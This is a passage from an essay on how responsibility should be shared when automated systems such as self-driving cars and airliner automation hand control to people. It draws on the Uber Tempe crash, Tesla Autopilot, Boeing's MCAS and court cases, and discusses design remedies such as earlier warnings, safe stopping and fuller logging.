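The factory operator had the authority to refuse an alert but never a good reason to do so. The bankers who had to explain loan refusals had no authority to change them. In both cases, the person held responsible had little real control. A group of researchers that includes Abbink of TU Delft instead proposes the principle that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

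The principle is one of four properties that the group wants engineers to build into AI systems. Another is that designers should define in advance the morally important situations in which the system should operate. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone*, Abbink gives the example of a car driving itself on a motorway when a motorcyclist suddenly crosses in front of it and the driver has to take over. If the designers assign this situation to the driver, the principle requires that the driver have enough time to deal with it. If there isn't enough time, the car should handle the situation, or the driver should not have to answer for the result.

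Several measures can fix a mismatch between a person's ability, authority and responsibility. Training and longer warnings increase their ability, and a veto increases their authority. The British Act reduces their responsibility during the transition. Waymo removed the passenger's role in driving.

Negligence complicates the principle, because drivers should not escape blame by choosing to become less able to take over. The principle works better if "ability" means what a conscientious person could do in the same seat after supervising the same machine for the same time. By that standard, Rafaela Vasquez is still at fault, because a conscientious operator would have been watching the road. The Volvo drivers who were looking straight ahead and still hit the garbage bag have a much better defense.

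### How far the argument holds

Machines often hand over the cases they cannot handle, but those cases are not always hard for people. An attentive driver could easily have avoided the fire trucks that Teslas hit on Autopilot. Machines also hand over control when they have not reached their limits. Claude Code, for example, stops more often to offer its user a choice than to get approval. Silent handovers are a worse problem than the premise suggests, because nothing tells the person to take over.

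The evidence that supervision weakens people is strong, but the size of the effect depends on the design. No experiment supports the tenfold difference in the invented example. Drivers respond about one second faster on their second takeover, and none of the Volvo drivers who reported low trust in the car crashed. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on people working with AI, likewise finds that more autonomy can be good or bad, depending on how control is shared, how smoothly responsibility moves and whether the person stays aware of what is happening. Variable autonomy could help by keeping people in practice, as Bainbridge suggested. The danger is greatest in designs that combine long, uneventful supervision with sudden demands for help.

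The weakest premise is that responsibility follows formal control at the moment of harm. People who read about invented crashes often judge this way, and so did the prosecutors in Gardena and Tempe. But the Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France, a Florida jury held Tesla liable for a third of the harm in a crash that the driver could have prevented, and Boeing received most of the blame for the 737 MAX. Official rules also differ. The US rule on pilots in command assigns responsibility to the person in charge, while the British Act deliberately separates the two for a few seconds.

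Variable autonomy puts a person at the controls when many failures happen, but that doesn't automatically make the person responsible. Courts, companies, regulators and reporters decide how much being at the controls should matter. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, which is about people supervising drone swarms, similarly concludes that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organization spells out who is accountable for what.

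### When operators accept the role knowingly

An operator who agreed to supervise a machine, knowing what the job involved, has less reason to complain about being held responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice, as people do with drunk drivers.

They extend this to pilots. Airliners have systems that steer them away from collisions, and pilots can override these systems. On an earlier argument by van den Hoven, a pilot should check before a flight whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone else check. If he skips the check and the equipment then prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for the result.

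However, the pilot depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and they are responsible if a proper check would not have revealed the problem. Designers also have a duty not to make that check impossible or unreasonably difficult. Boeing failed that duty when it left MCAS out of the manuals, so the Lion Air pilots could not have knowingly accepted the risk. Vasquez knew much more about her job, but she did not know that Uber had turned off the Volvo's automatic brakes.

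People can accept the role knowingly only if they also understand how supervising will affect them, and telling them may not be enough. In the Volvo experiment, drivers who took a class on the car's limits crashed about as often as those who only read a manual. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend new forms of training and licensing, as well as psychological research into whether drivers can do what designers expect of them. The research seems more urgent because training cannot fix an unreasonable expectation.

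Some operators are not free to refuse an automated system. A soldier, for example, may have volunteered for the army but had no say over its software. Devitt worries about militaries that "cook" good soldiers by making them answer for decisions that an AI system has largely made for them.

### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

Under the test of causation used in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), an operator can take on causal responsibility without the company losing any, so the word "shifting" can mislead. A person is causally responsible for an event if what they did was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring it about, even if it was not the only cause or the most important one. In Tempe, Vasquez's looking down and Uber's decision to turn off City Safety both meet this test.

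Douer and Meyer discuss an alternative to their own measure that gives each person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference between harm and no harm. Vasquez and Uber could each probably have prevented Herzberg's death with nothing else changed, so *N* is 0 and the score is 1 for both. The two scores add up to 2 because they are not shares of a total. If two faults had each been enough to cause the crash, correcting one would have prevented it only if someone also corrected the other, so each would score one half.

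Civil courts have to divide responsibility, as the jury in *Benavides* did, because someone must pay a particular sum. Moral blame and criminal guilt need not add up to 100 percent, so a driver can still be responsible even if the structural argument is right that a design contributed to the crash.

People often reason as if there were a fixed amount of blame to divide, as Meier and colleagues' participants did. An operator's obvious mistake can then protect a company from blame, even if the mistake was real and the operator deserves some blame for it.

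### Designs that correct the mismatch

Warning people earlier is the most obvious remedy. Uber's radar detected Herzberg while there was plenty of room to stop, so an alarm when the software first failed to classify her would probably have saved her, if Vasquez had responded.

This would cause more false alarms. Douer and Meyer distinguish between compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't). The Tesla drivers who hit fire trucks were relying on the absence of an alarm. More frequent alarms would give drivers less silence to rely on, but if most of the alarms were false, drivers would probably start to ignore them. The factory's alert is easy to obey because it is almost always right, whereas a car that sounded an alarm at every object it could not identify would usually be wrong.

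Designers can also stop assuming that the person is paying attention. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a method that compares the expected outcome of leaving the machine in control with that of letting the person take over, using an estimate of how likely the person is to intervene. The less attentive the person is, the larger the advantage of human control must be before they take over. In a car, an inattentive driver would therefore get control later, when the situation was worse, so a carmaker should use such an estimate to warn the driver sooner or begin stopping the car.

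A car that can stop safely by itself depends much less on the person. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest this remedy for the 2016 Tesla crash, and it fits Methnani and colleagues' warning that the person may not respond. If the car in the invented example could have stopped safely in 80 of the 100 handovers that ended in a crash, the number of human errors would fall to 20. If the car caused a crash while stopping, the log would correctly record a machine error. Stopping in a live motorway lane is less satisfactory, since under the British Act the person who missed the request may still be held responsible. An airplane cannot stop in flight, so its designers need other safe responses. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, for example, does not activate if its two sensors disagree.

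Changing the surroundings can also reduce the number of difficult handovers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. This would be expensive, but neither the software nor the driver would have to handle the hardest cases.

Finally, investigators need records of when the machine first detected a problem, when it sounded a warning, what it displayed and how much time it left the person to respond. Recording only who had control at the moment of impact can make matters worse, because it will usually show that the person did. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* cautions that logs and formal sign-offs can demonstrate control on paper without helping anyone exercise judgment.

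The most useful figure would be how often other people failed in the same kind of handover. If one driver in ten crashes when the car hands over in a certain way, that is strong evidence about the design and should lead the carmaker to change it. Only the carmaker is likely to have that figure. In *Benavides* the plaintiffs needed an expert to recover the data from a single crash, and a driver on trial cannot collect data on everyone else's handovers.
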